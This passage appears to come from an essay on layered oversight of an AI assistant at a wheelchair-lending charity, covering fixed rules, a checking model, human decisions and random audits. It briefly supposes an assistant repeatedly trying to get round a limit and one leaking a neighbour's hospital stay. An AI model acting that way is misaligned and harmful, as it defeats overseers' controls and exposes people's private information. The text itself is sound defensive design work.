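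Some decisions should go to a person regardless of the model's assessment. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for a particular kind of action always prompts the user before the model reviews the action. The charity needs the same safeguard for payments to new accounts and for public statements. Wang and colleagues suggest that models could also help earlier, by raising unclear points in a request while the user is still thinking about the task.

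An audit has to include actions that the model allowed, because those include any errors it missed. Someone should choose them at random, with extra checks on the riskier kinds. If a volunteer reads 60 emails and finds nothing wrong, up to about 5% of such emails could still be faulty, so one clean month is weak evidence that the checking works. The director can also plant errors to test the model, which avoids the problem of making a volunteer feel spied on. Reviewing some blocked actions would also show whether the assistant keeps trying to get round the same limit.

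Three of the assistant's actions would then work like this:

| Action | Fixed rule | Model | Person | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a borrower who asks when the charity is open | Send only to the address on her loan record | Blocks details about anyone else | A volunteer sees blocked replies | 20 sent replies a month |
| Pay £2,400 to a supplier with new bank details | Hold every payment to a new account | Points out what has changed | The treasurer rings the supplier and decides | A sample of paid invoices every three months |
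| Reply in public about the faulty wheelchair | Post only the fixed reply without approval | Checks the draft against the inspection record | The technician checks the facts and the director decides | The trustees read the exchange at their next meeting |

Suppose the borrower's email also asks whether her neighbour still has his wheelchair, and the assistant replies that he is in hospital. The checking model can read the reply, but if it works like auto mode's reviewer, it doesn't receive the loan record that the detail came from. Claude Code lets developers attach a note to a tool's result for the reviewer to read. The charity's software could use such a note to mark the detail as coming from another borrower's record, which would give the checking model a clear reason to block the reply.

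The checking model can point out that the bank details for the payment are new, but it can't release the money even if it finds nothing suspicious. A good forgery might fool it as easily as it would fool the assistant.

In the journalist's case, the checking model can catch a claim that the inspection record doesn't support. But suppose the assistant prepares two accurate drafts. One gives the date of the chair's last inspection. The other also asks everyone with the same model of wheelchair to stop using it until the technician has checked it. The second draft is safer, but it would leave several borrowers without a wheelchair for a week and might alarm people over a fault that only one chair has. Even if the checking model found no errors in either draft, the director would still have to choose between them.
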